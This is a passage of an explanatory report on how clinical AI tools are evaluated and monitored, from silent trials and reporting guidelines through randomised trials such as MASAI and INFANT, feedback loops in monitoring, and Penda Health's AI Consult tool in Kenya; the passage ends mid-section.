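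Patients may not know that a trial is taking place. The Toronto researchers did not need written consent from the children's guardians. Harvard AIM's *Ethical standards for AI clinical trials* argues that researchers should at least tell patients when their data is used in an AI trial that may affect clinical decisions. The argument applies most directly once staff can see the tool's flags, since a fully hidden tool does not affect decisions. It also applies to a silent trial whose rules allow researchers to intervene, because the tool could then change a patient's treatment.

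### The first live use

Once staff can see the flags, researchers have to study the staff as well as the tool. *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022) sets out what a paper about such a study should contain. The guideline, called DECIDE-AI, covers early, small-scale studies in which a tool's advice affects real care. It drew on 151 experts from 18 countries, including clinicians, engineers, regulators and patients' representatives. It has 17 items specific to AI and 10 that could apply to most kinds of study.

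Leonard-Hawkhead, Higgins and colleagues (2025), in *AI for glaucoma, Are we reporting well?*, reprint the full checklist. These parts matter most for oversight tools:

| Topic | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Users | How they recruited users, how they decided on the number, and who the users were |
| Training | How users became familiar with the tool before the study |
| Workflow | When staff used the tool, who made the final decision and whether the work changed significantly |
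| Agreement | How often users agreed with the tool, why they departed from its advice and whether it changed their minds |
| Errors | How often the tool, the equipment or the users made significant errors, the apparent causes and whether anyone could correct them |
| Safety | Any risks or harm to patients, including indirect harm |
| Changes to the tool | What changed during the study, when and why, and how results differed afterwards |

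The experts debated at length whether users should count as research participants, and concluded that they should. If five enthusiastic specialists try a tool, their results are weak evidence of how tired junior doctors will use it, so readers need to know who took part. Users also supply data of their own, such as their reasons for rejecting a flag, and researchers may need their consent to collect it.

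Opinions were also mixed on changing a tool during a study. In a large comparative trial, a change halfway through makes the result hard to interpret because patients before and after it received different interventions. In a small early study, however, if nurses overlook a flag because it appears on the wrong screen, researchers can move it and see whether that helps. Vasey and colleagues accept such changes if researchers make them safely and report them openly, so that a stable version can go into the larger trial.

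For a similar reason, the guideline makes a comparison group optional. A study with 200 patients in each group might record 20 deaths without the tool and 16 with it, but chance could easily produce that difference. An early study is better suited to testing whether people notice the flags, understand them and have time to respond.

DECIDE-AI leaves out users' trust in the tool because researchers have no accepted way to measure it. Vasey and colleagues still consider it important, since trust changes with experience and affects when a larger trial should start collecting data. The American radiologists, for example, rejected far fewer of the blood-clot tool's flags after the first year. The guideline does cover learning curves, which show how users' performance changes with practice and could give some warning.

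DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting studies. It helps readers see what researchers did and did not do, but it does not certify that a tool is safe. Researchers can satisfy an item by stating that they did not examine something and explaining why, so a paper could follow the whole checklist and still describe a dangerous tool or a badly designed study. Vasey and colleagues caution that following the guideline is not a sign of sound methods and does not replace approval by regulators.

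Reporting has been poor so far, at least in research on glaucoma, an eye disease. Leonard-Hawkhead and colleagues scored 19 studies of AI tools for diagnosing it against the DECIDE-AI reporting guideline. On average, the papers covered 85% of the general items but only 30% of those specific to AI, and none mentioned DECIDE-AI. About half of the studies came out before the guideline, so the scores are not an entirely fair test of it. The reviewers also used patients' consent to identify early clinical studies, which probably let in some where no clinician used the tool, and these would have had little to report about users.

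Live studies can be hard to find. *Artificial intelligence-driven decision support for patients with acute respiratory failure* found six eligible studies among 5,987 search results.

### Moving from one phase to the next

DECIDE-AI covers one stage of testing. Other researchers have tried to plan the whole sequence by borrowing the phases of drug trials, as Park, Jackson and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating artificial intelligence in medicine*, did. A more recent scheme by Jacqueline You and colleagues is meant for health systems that introduce AI tools, including tools that do not count as medical devices. Anbil and Khot (2026), in *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials*, describe its four phases:

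| Phase | What the health system does |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety | Tests the tool on past records or in silence, checks for bias and plans how staff would use it |
| 2. Efficacy | Runs the tool on live data with little or no visibility to staff, and decides who will act on its output |
| 3. Effectiveness | Lets staff use the tool in several settings and compares results with standard care |
| 4. Monitoring | Watches for declining accuracy, harm and bias during wide use, and updates or withdraws the tool |

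The comparison with drug trials helps with planning but can mislead. People in a phase 1 drug trial take the drug, whereas under You's scheme a tool can pass through phase 1 and much of phase 2 without any clinician seeing its output. Because a hidden tool can't help patients, "efficacy" at that point means accuracy on live data. Vasey and colleagues compare their small live studies to phases 1 and 2 of drug testing. Two hospitals could therefore both say that a tool had completed phase 2 when staff at one had used it for months and staff at the other had never seen it. A hospital that follows You's scheme should add a small live study before it expands to several settings.

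Anbil and Khot list activities for each phase but set no numerical thresholds that a tool must meet before it moves to the next. Their closest equivalent is that the tool should not influence decisions until the team has thoroughly vetted its performance, which leaves a lot to the hospital's judgement. American hospitals can use AI they have built themselves without FDA certification, so the people who decide whether a tool is ready may be its builders.

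A hospital could make the decision to move to the next phase harder to sway by writing down its conditions in advance. Before showing a sepsis alert to anyone, it might require two months in a row with a sensitivity of at least 80%, no more than six flags per nurse per shift, and scores missing for fewer than 2% of patients. Before expanding the alert beyond one ward, it might require that staff act on most correct flags and still find as many unflagged cases as before, and that someone has explained every serious error. These numbers are examples, and the right ones depend on how harmful a miss or a false flag would be. The hospital also needs conditions for going back a phase, such as when a software update changes the tool.

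### Many frameworks, few tests

You's scheme is one of many. *Implementation frameworks for end-to-end clinical AI* lists sequences of three to seven stages, all published between 2019 and 2022, and derives another, called SALIENT. Hospitals have little evidence for choosing among them.

*Evaluation Frameworks for Clinical AI Incorporating Validation Strategies* (López Medina, 2026) reviewed 46 frameworks for evaluating or reporting on clinical AI. Only two had been empirically validated: a scoring system for the quality of AI studies and a questionnaire about what makes decision-support tools succeed. Their validation covered such things as whether different scorers agreed, and did not show that patients are safer where hospitals use the framework. None of the 46 met the review's criteria for validation and performance. Of the ten ethical principles the review assessed, human oversight received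 the least coverage, with a score of 24%.

These figures probably make the field look somewhat worse than it is. By the review's own descriptions, some of the 46 are not evaluation frameworks, including a guide to writing prompts for public health work, a simulation study of sample sizes and a survey of guidance on AI in dental education. The criteria also fit some documents poorly. DECIDE-AI gets no credit for technical performance, although it is meant to get researchers to report their results, not to tell them which accuracy measures to use.

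The central criticism still holds despite these objections. López Medina points out that many of the publications propose ways to evaluate AI without testing how the proposals work in routine care. Vasey and colleagues cite evidence that an older guideline, for randomised trials, improved the quality of reporting, so DECIDE-AI may eventually do the same. Better reporting alone would not show that a staged scheme protects patients. Researchers could test this by comparing hospitals that follow such a scheme with hospitals that adopt similar tools in their usual way, and counting the faults that reach patients. They would also have to count the harm to patients when extra testing delays a good tool.

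## Randomised trials and monitoring after release

A tool can do well in a silent trial and a small live study without anyone knowing whether it helps patients. To find out, researchers must estimate how similar patients would have fared without it. The most reliable way is a randomised trial, which assigns the tool at random. Once a tool is in general use, hospitals usually have no comparison group. Staff also act on the tool's flags, which changes the outcomes a hospital would use to check whether the flags were right.

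### What randomisation adds

Comparing death rates before and after the American health system introduced its blood-clot tool couldn't establish whether the tool did harm, partly because the later period included the Covid-19 pandemic. Such a comparison mixes the tool's effect with the effects of everything else that changed. Researchers can adjust only for changes they have measured, such as patients' ages.

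Suppose the health system had instead tossed a coin for each patient and shown radiologists the tool's result only on heads. The pandemic would then have affected both groups about equally, and so would any other change, measured or not. The groups could still differ by chance, but statisticians can calculate how large that difference is likely to be, and its likely size shrinks as the trial grows.

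Trials usually analyse patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if staff ignored the tool. This is called intention-to-treat analysis. If doctors dismiss most of an accurate tool's flags, the trial will show little benefit. That result helps a hospital decide whether to install the tool, but it doesn't explain why the benefit was small, so a good trial also records what staff did with the flags.

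### Patients, clinicians or wards

Randomising individual patients gives the most precise result for a given number of patients, but the same clinicians usually treat both groups. A midwife who has often seen the tool mark a pattern as dangerous may start to recognise that pattern in women assigned to care without the tool. Researchers call this contamination. Suppose clinicians miss 20 of every 100 problems before the trial and 10 with the tool. If they learn from the tool and miss only 15 without it, the measured reduction will be 5, half the true benefit. Contamination can also exaggerate the benefit. If clinicians come to rely on the tool, as may have happened in the Polish colonoscopy centres, and miss 25 without it, the measured reduction will be 15 instead of 10.

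Researchers can instead randomise clinicians, so that each one always works with the tool or always works without it. Clinicians may still pass on what they have learned to colleagues, and one patient may see several clinicians. Randomising whole wards or hospitals reduces both problems. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) say that the best way to test whether a prediction model is safe to use is a trial that randomises groups, such as the patients of each caregiver.

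Randomising wards requires more patients than randomising individuals. Patients on the same ward share staff and routines, so their outcomes tend to be alike and each extra patient adds less information. With *m* patients per ward and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ times as many patients. If the correlation is only 0.01, that is about twice as many for 100 patients per ward and about eleven times as many for 1,000. Adding wards therefore helps more than adding patients to the same wards.

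A hospital that plans to introduce a tool everywhere can still randomise the order. In a stepped rollout, all wards start without the tool and switch to it in a random sequence. The Saudi sepsis trial uses this design, with the alert running unseen on each ward until that ward's turn. Managers often find a stepped rollout easier to accept than permanently denying some wards the tool. But more wards have the tool in later months, so if deaths are falling for another reason, researchers may wrongly credit the tool. They have to adjust for this by comparing wards with and without the tool at the same time.

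### What trial reports should contain

Two guidelines from 2020 set out what researchers should report when a trial tests AI. SPIRIT-AI covers the protocol, which is the plan researchers write before the trial. CONSORT-AI covers the report of the results. They add 15 and 14 items, respectively, to older guidelines for trials in general.

Under both SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI, researchers should state the software's version, purpose and intended users. They should explain how they obtained the input data and what they did when data were missing or too poor to use, which would cover the photographs that Google's eye-screening tool rejected. They should also describe the skills users needed, the form of the output and how it contributed to decisions, and state whether other people can access the tool or its code. SPIRIT-AI calls for a plan to find and analyse the tool's errors, and CONSORT-AI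 calls for the results of that analysis or a reason for not doing one. Like DECIDE-AI, these are reporting guidelines, so a trial can follow them and still be too small or measure the wrong outcome.

*Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) found that only 12 of 63 trials published since the start of 2021 cited CONSORT-AI, a reporting guideline for AI trials. Across all 86 trials in the review, 70 (81%) reported a favourable main result, but that figure is a poor guide to how often AI tools help patients. About half of the trials measured diagnostic performance, such as the number of growths a doctor found, and even random flags could raise that number by making doctors look again. Most trials took place at a single centre, the median trial had 359 patients, and four groups ran 24 of the 37 trials in gastroenterology.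 Trials with disappointing results may also have gone unpublished.

### Breast screening in Sweden

The MASAI trial was much larger and measured something closer to patients' health. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomised 105,934 women at four Swedish screening sites. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The system also marked suspicious areas for these radiologists.

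The main outcome was interval cancer, meaning a cancer that screening did not find and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening or within two years. This is a good test of a human-tool team, since it includes cancers that a radiologist overlooked because the software had marked nothing. Early studies of computer-aided detection could not reveal these cancers. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, which compared cancers found at screening (6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without). Interval cancers take time to appear, so the analysis could not yet show how many cancers the radiologists had missed.

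The full results appeared in January 2026 in Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts of cancers come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026):

| | With AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
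| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether AI was not much worse than standard reading. The researchers defined this as an interval cancer rate no more than 20% higher. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the standard rate, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below 1.20, so AI met the criterion. But the interval includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. The press release that ecancer published announced a 12% reduction, while *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* described the difference as non-significant. The trial was a success because screening with AI was about as safe and, according to the interim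 analysis, radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

The rise in sensitivity is probably partly due to how the trial calculated it, as the share of all known cancers that screening found. There were 420 known cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, but women were assigned at random, so the true numbers should have been similar. Most of the extra 65 are probably cancers that would otherwise have surfaced more than two years later, or never. Finding some of them early may save lives, but finding others may lead to needless treatment. If each group had 355 cancers that would have surfaced within two years, screening with AI caught 273 of them, a sensitivity of 77% rather than 80.5%.

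The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of mammography machine and fairly experienced radiologists. Screening programmes that differ in these ways may get different results.

### Fetal monitoring in Britain and Ireland

During labour, staff often monitor the baby's heart rate continuously for signs that the baby is short of oxygen. The traces are hard to read, and in past cases staff have often taken more than an hour to notice an abnormality. The INFANT software analyses the trace and shows a blue, yellow or red alert, depending on how serious the abnormality is, but doesn't recommend any action.

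*A study of an intelligent system to support decision making* (Brocklehurst, 2016), the trial's protocol, describes three offline studies by the group that developed the software, which found that it interpreted stored traces as well as expert obstetricians did. In labours that had ended in stillbirth, it indicated a need for action more than six hours before staff had acted. Brocklehurst thought it reasonable to expect fewer deaths if hospitals used the software.

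*Computerised interpretation of fetal heart rate during labour (INFANT)* (Brocklehurst, Field and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial that randomised 47,062 women at 24 maternity units. Both groups had continuous monitoring on the same computer system, but staff saw the alerts for only one group. The main outcome combined deaths, brain injury and certain admissions to intensive or special care. It occurred in 172 babies in the group with alerts and 171 in the group without, or 0.7% of each. The confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates, 0.82 to 1.25, makes a reduction of more than about 18% unlikely. The researchers also found no difference between the groups in development at age two, based on about 6,700 of the children.

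Contamination is one possible explanation. The same staff cared for both groups, and *Generational Leaps in Intrapartum Fetal Surveillance* calls the results questionable partly because exposure to the software may have improved their unaided reading of the traces. Brocklehurst and colleagues had anticipated this, and argued that some clinicians are poor at recognising patterns and would learn little from the software, so it should still have helped them. The trial can't show whether contamination affected the results, because it had no units where staff never used the software.

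The evidence better supports a different explanation, that recognising the abnormality wasn't the main problem. A panel reviewed 71 babies with a poor outcome and signs of oxygen shortage in their blood. It judged that better care might have changed the outcome in 14 of 35 cases with the software and 13 of 36 without it. Most of the preventable harm seemed to occur because staff recognised the abnormality but failed to respond properly. In those cases staff already knew that something was wrong, so learning from the software could not have hidden a benefit.

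About 97% of the women had at least one alert, and the median was nine per labour. Even red alerts occurred in 11% of labours, while only 0.7% of babies had a poor outcome. An expert who checked 473 final red alerts judged only 58% to be valid, and 27% arose because the monitor had picked up the mother's heartbeat.

The researchers could examine these explanations because they had planned for a null result. After the trial, they ran the software on the control group's stored traces to see when alerts would have appeared. This timing meant that, unlike in the Kenyan trial of AI Consult, nobody had to decide whether to pass on a hidden warning while the patient was still in danger. The researchers also counted how often staff signed entries at the bedside, to check whether they were leaving women alone because they relied on the software. The rate was 4.2 an hour in both groups, which gives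 no sign that this happened. Staff with the software took slightly more blood samples from babies, and their patients had 13% fewer yellow alerts per hour, so the software seems to have changed care a little without improving outcomes.

### When a working tool looks broken

Once every ward has a tool, a hospital can no longer compare patients with and without it. The hospital might instead check whether flagged patients later deteriorate, but this can be misleading if the flags lead to effective treatment.

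Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without extra treatment. A tool flags 80 of them and 120 others, and treatment prevents half of the flagged cases:

| | If nobody acts on the flags | If treatment prevents half of the flagged cases |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged patients who don't | 120 | 160 |
| Unflagged patients who deteriorate | 20 | 20 |
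| Unflagged patients who don't | 780 | 780 |
| Observed positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Observed sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Observed AUC | 0.83 | 0.75 |

The tool has spared 40 patients, but all three measures have fallen. If treatment prevented every flagged case, the observed positive predictive value and sensitivity would both be zero.

The hospital couldn't detect this from its records of flags and outcomes alone. Another hospital could record exactly the numbers in the right-hand column even though its tool had helped nobody. This would happen if only 60 of its patients were going to deteriorate, the tool flagged 40 of them and 160 others, and treatment never worked.

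Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe the same bias in a model that predicts which patients will soon return to hospital. If doctors arrange follow-up appointments for patients with high scores, fewer of those patients return, and the model's flags look less accurate than they are. They list other ways a model can distort its own data. For example, emergency doctors may be more likely to readmit a patient the model has labelled high-risk, which would make the model look more accurate than it is.

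The problem is less serious when a tool detects something that is already there. Flagging a brain scan doesn't change whether it shows a bleed, so experts can reread the scan later and judge whether the flag was right. As in a silent trial, they also need to check some unflagged cases.

### When a harmful tool looks accurate

Van Amsterdam and colleagues describe the opposite case, a self-fulfilling prediction. In their hypothetical example, a hospital wants to give less radiotherapy to patients with incurable cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model that predicts survival from the tumour's growth rate, then treats only the patients with the longest predicted survival. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withholds it from the patients who would benefit most.

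The model's accuracy can improve as a result. Suppose that 100 patients have fast-growing tumours and 100 have slow-growing ones. When everyone receives radiotherapy, 40 of the first group and 70 of the second survive for six months. When the hospital stops giving radiotherapy to the first group, 20 of them survive, while the second group's results stay the same. Twenty more people have died, but the model's AUC has risen from 0.65 to 0.75 because growth rate now more clearly separates survivors from non-survivors.

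A hospital that monitored only the AUC would keep this harmful model and might withdraw the helpful one in the earlier table. Calibration, the match between predicted and actual risk, is more informative. The model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it to choose treatments, it has made no difference to outcomes, either because it didn't change anyone's treatment or because the changes had no effect. A useful model should therefore lose some calibration, and the hospital has to find out whether patients are doing better or worse than predicted. The researchers' proofs about AUC cover a simplified setting, in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model divides patients into two groups.

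*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital denies it to patients with a predicted chance of survival below 10%, the rule may exclude people who have had stem-cell transplants, and more of them may then die. The machine might later improve enough to save them, but doctors would have no evidence of this because these patients would never receive it.

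*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. The idea applies far beyond medicine. In the paper's example, a bank charges a loan applicant higher interest because it expects a default, and the higher interest makes default more likely. Developers often treat the resulting change in the data as ordinary drift and retrain the model. Repeated retraining may eventually produce a stable model, which no longer changes when retrained on the data it has helped to create.

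A stable model can still be harmful. If the hospital retrained its radiotherapy model, the new version would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours. Those patients would still not receive treatment, and 20% would survive. The model would now be well calibrated, so the hospital would lose its main sign that something was wrong.

### Finding out what would have happened

Hospitals can try to correct statistically for the effects of treatment. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) discusses a sepsis system that estimates a patient's risk of septic shock under standard care. Evaluating the system only on patients who received no extra treatment is simple, but those patients may not be typical. Suppose doctors give extra treatment to 180 of 200 flagged patients, leaving out the 20 who look healthiest. If 2 of those 20 deteriorate, the positive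 predictive value appears to be 10%, even if 40% of all the flagged patients would have deteriorated without extra treatment.

Statisticians can give more weight to untreated patients who resemble the treated ones. This works only if the record contains the doctors' reasons for treating, and if some similar patients went untreated. When doctors treat everyone with a very high score, the hospital has no untreated patients with similar scores to compare them with.

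Randomly withholding some flags solves this problem. If the hospital in the earlier table hid one flag in ten, it would hide 20 for every 1,000 patients. About 8 of the 20 patients with hidden flags (40%) would deteriorate, compared with 20% of those whose flags staff saw. The 40% shows the tool's accuracy and the difference of 20 percentage points shows its benefit, assuming that staff don't treat the patients with hidden flags anyway.

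But about 4 of those 8 patients would have been spared if staff had seen their flags, and hiding flags does more harm the better the tool works. Twenty hidden flags are also too few for a reliable estimate, because the margin of error is about 21 percentage points either way. Hiding 200 flags would reduce the margin to about 7 points, but would lead to about 40 avoidable deteriorations.

As in a silent trial, withholding flags is harder to defend once there is good evidence that they help. A major update or a change in the patient population can make the benefit uncertain again, which might justify a short period of withholding. An ethics committee could require a stopping rule and exclude the most dangerous cases. The hospital could also withhold only flags just above the threshold, where the risk to patients is lower. It should tell patients that it withholds some flags, since they would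 reasonably assume that staff see all of them.

Some alternatives to a randomised trial don't require removing any patient's flag. A hospital can compare patients just above the flagging threshold with those just below it. The two groups should be nearly alike apart from the flag, so a sharp difference in outcomes suggests that the flag has an effect. This comparison measures the effect only near the threshold and requires many patients. During a stepped rollout, the hospital can also compare wards that have the tool with wards still waiting for it, but only until every ward has it.

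Another approach is to look for signs of error without waiting for outcomes. *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which five other models check a tool that detects brain bleeds. If they disagree with the tool, the radiologist receives a warning. In a test on nearly 3,000 scans, these warnings were useful when the tool had reported a bleed. When it had reported none and bleeds were rare, the false warnings often outweighed the benefit. The models also tended to fail on scans that radiologists find difficult, so their agreement with the tool is least reliable where a radiologist most needs help.

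### Monitoring guidance in 2026

Fang and colleagues report that most AI systems in use in radiology lack robust monitoring. In March 2026, the Royal College of Radiologists published detailed guidance for British hospitals, *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*. The College asks each department to put a named person in charge and to monitor whether staff use the tool as intended, whether it processes every relevant scan promptly, and whether its findings are accurate.

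Departments should check the tool's output against laboratory results or patients' final outcomes where possible, and track how often staff disagree with it. They should report any incident that harmed or nearly harmed a patient to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which regulates medical devices in Britain. Since October 2024, regulations have also required hospitals to keep a list of software that helps interpret X-rays and other scans using ionising radiation, including the current version and the year they installed it.

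Version records matter because a tool's performance can change even if its own code doesn't. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026) describes an evaluation in which a software update to a mammography machine slightly altered its images. The AI model stayed the same, but the share of women it would have recalled for further tests tripled. The expert group whose views the paper presents, hosted by the MHRA, recommends judging a change by its speed, size, cause and effect on patients.

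British law also requires manufacturers to monitor their devices after sale, and the FDA's guiding principles for machine learning call for monitoring models in use. Van Amsterdam and colleagues object that the FDA's principles and similar European advice focus mostly on predictive accuracy, which can't reveal a harmful self-fulfilling prediction. The British radiologists' guidance is somewhat broader, because it also asks departments to track follow-up scans, referrals and other effects on care. Most of the tools it covers detect conditions already visible on a scan, so accuracy is a more reliable guide for them than for a tool that predicts sepsis.

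Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*, propose that hospitals monitor accuracy and patients' outcomes separately, and treat neither as proof of the tool's effect. A worrying change in either would trigger a formal study, such as a new randomised trial. They consider conventional trials too slow and rigid for software that keeps changing, and recommend designs that researchers can adapt during the trial.

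### Rules for planned updates

A developer that improves a medical device may need the regulator's permission again, which could discourage useful updates. Since December 2022, American law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, explains how the developer will make and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The developer can release updates without a new application if they follow the plan. Changes outside the plan may still need one.

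The MHRA, the FDA and Health Canada published joint, non-binding principles for change control plans in 2023. Under these principles, a plan should cover specific, limited changes, rest on evidence, reflect the level of risk and be transparent to users. Developers should also monitor the device throughout its life. The group convened by the MHRA sees these plans as a way to respond to drift without losing regulatory oversight.

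A plan that tests only accuracy on recent records could approve a dangerous update. In the earlier table, 40% of flagged patients would have deteriorated without the extra treatment, and 20% did with it. A model retrained on those records would estimate such patients' risk at 20%, which would look accurate in a test on the same records. If the hospital's threshold for flagging were 30%, the new version would stop flagging these patients, staff would stop giving them the extra treatment, and 40 more patients in every 1,000 would deteriorate. Developers can reduce this danger by training the model to predict the risk patients would face without the extra treatment, which requires the same kinds of adjustment or withheld flags as monitoring does.

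A trial's results may also stop applying once the software is updated. MASAI tested version 1.7 of its software. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave its highest score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Both versions gave their highest score to about 45% of interval cancers. This suggests version 2.1 is at least as accurate, but it doesn't show how radiologists would respond to it. They may search less carefully with a tool they trust more.

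## AI Consult: one safeguard followed from audit to randomised trial

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Most patients see clinical officers, who train for three years, spend a fourth year as supervised interns, and then diagnose and prescribe without a doctor present. Since February 2024, a tool called AI Consult has let them check their work with a language model. Penda and outside researchers have tested it with an audit, a larger review of records, a live comparison and a randomised trial. In each test after the first, they learned something they had missed in the one before.

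### A clean audit

In version 1, a clinician who wanted advice clicked a button in the patient's electronic record, chose a type of feedback and received a written response. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how Penda's quality team audited 100 randomly chosen cases soon after the launch. The team scored each response from 1 (actively harmful) to 5 (outstanding). It gave 64 responses a 5, 21 a 4 and 14 a 3, and could not judge one because the visit had too few notes. The team found no unsafe responses.

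Clinicians used the tool in only about 60% of visits, and often ignored correct and useful advice when they did. Use took months to reach even that level. Obong'o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, found that it rose from 4% of visits to 47% over the first eight months. Some clinicians said they consulted the tool only for complex or unclear cases. Any tool that works only on request has this weakness, because a clinician who is confident but wrong has no reason to consult it.

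A larger review then cast doubt on the audit's clean result. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), a panel of Kenyan doctors examined 1,469 records from July to September 2024. The panel found potentially harmful recommendations in 115 (7.8%), and rated 37 of these as major concerns and 78 as minor.

If 7.8% of responses were harmful, a random sample of 99 would contain none only about once in 3,000 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain the difference. The panel probably applied a stricter standard than Penda's own team, and it reviewed only the tool's longest type of response, which gave it more advice to fault. Luck is more plausible for major concerns alone, since a sample of 99 would miss them all about 8% of the time. Finding no harm in 99 cases is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, which could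 mean harmful responses in 12,000 of Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year.

The panel also judged that clinicians had fully or partly adopted 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations (58%). By contrast, the tool's good advice reduced the danger in only about 22% of the cases where the clinician's own notes had raised a safety concern. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. But when they rechecked the major concerns, most were omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already chosen. A clinician can "adopt" that kind of advice by changing nothing, whereas following helpful advice usually means revising a decision. Some of the gap may therefore reflect reluctance to change a plan rather than a preference for bad advice. Follow-up reviews found no patients harmed by the recommendations.

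### From a button to a traffic light

Penda introduced version 2 in January 2025 to deal with the low use. It checks every visit without waiting for a request. Each time a clinician finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the notes so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggestion. Green appears as a tick and means no concerns. Yellow appears as a bell that the clinician can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, though the clinician can leave the decision unchanged.

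Penda's staff fixed several faults before the launch. They first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, but by then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. In another early design, acknowledging one red alert triggered a new check of half-written notes, which could produce another red alert, and so on. The model also raised too many red alerts about gaps in patients' histories. The gaps were real, but filling them all would have changed how the clinics work, so Penda relaxed the threshold by rewriting the model's instructions.

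Other faults appeared only in the clinics. When Penda's staff sat with clinicians during ordinary visits, they saw that responses often arrived too late to be useful. The tool had been fast enough in testing, but it slowed down when many clinicians used it at the same time. Engineers rewrote the code and cut the average response time to under three seconds. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) also reports that during this period the checks sometimes failed to start, and that the tool flagged missing blood pressure readings for children, which Penda doesn't routinely take.

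Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, so an accurate alert about the prescription came too late, however fast the software was. Penda had to persuade these clinicians to write notes during the visit. An offline test would not have revealed this problem, because a stored record shows what the clinician wrote but not whether the patient was still in the room.

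### Alerts left in red

From 30 January 2025, Penda gave version 2 to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians. For the other half, the tool ran in the background and logged the alerts they would have received. Penda did this as a quality improvement project, but the random assignment made it much like a trial.

To see whether clinicians acted on the alerts, Penda tracked its "left in red" rate, the share of visits in which the tool's last response in any category was red. Fixing the problem behind a red alert will probably turn the next check yellow or green, but the visit stays red if the clinician acknowledges the alert and changes nothing.

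In the first weeks, clinicians who could see the alerts left 35% to 40% of visits in red, about the same as clinicians whose alerts were hidden. Some red alerts clear without the tool's help because clinicians add to their notes during a visit. When alerts were hidden, 45% to 50% of visits started red but only about 40% ended red. Without this comparison, Penda might have missed the failure and credited the tool with improvements that would have happened anyway.

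A high left-in-red rate can mean that clinicians did not see the alerts, did not read them, or read them and disagreed. Penda reviewed the alerts and found them generally sound, so disagreement was unlikely to be the main reason. OpenAI adds that clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not know how important the alerts were.

In March, Penda began a campaign to change this. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained the tool and coached others every week, and training sessions covered real cases in which a red alert had improved care. Penda also sent clinicians their own left-in-red rates and their rank among their peers, which surprised many of them. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it.

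Clinicians varied widely around the average. Those with the lowest rates (the 10th percentile) went from leaving 20% of visits in red to leaving none. At the 90th percentile, the rate worsened again towards the end, and Korom and colleagues suspect these clinicians had disengaged from the tool.

Coaching probably caused much of the fall, but the study can't show how much, because Penda had fixed the slow responses shortly before and no group of clinicians used the faster tool without coaching. The rate had also become a target, so clinicians could improve their ranking either by treating patients better or by writing whatever turned the alert green.

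The hidden alerts may also have contributed to two deaths. One patient, a young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat, died after seeing a clinician without access to the tool. The tool had logged several red alerts recommending closer examination of the heart and lungs, but the clinician could not see them. The other, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen, died after a visit to a clinician who did have the tool. The alerts recommended oxygen, but the visit was early in the first month, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them. Korom and colleagues report that reviewers considered both deaths potentially preventable if clinicians had used the tool correctly.

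### Fewer errors in the notes

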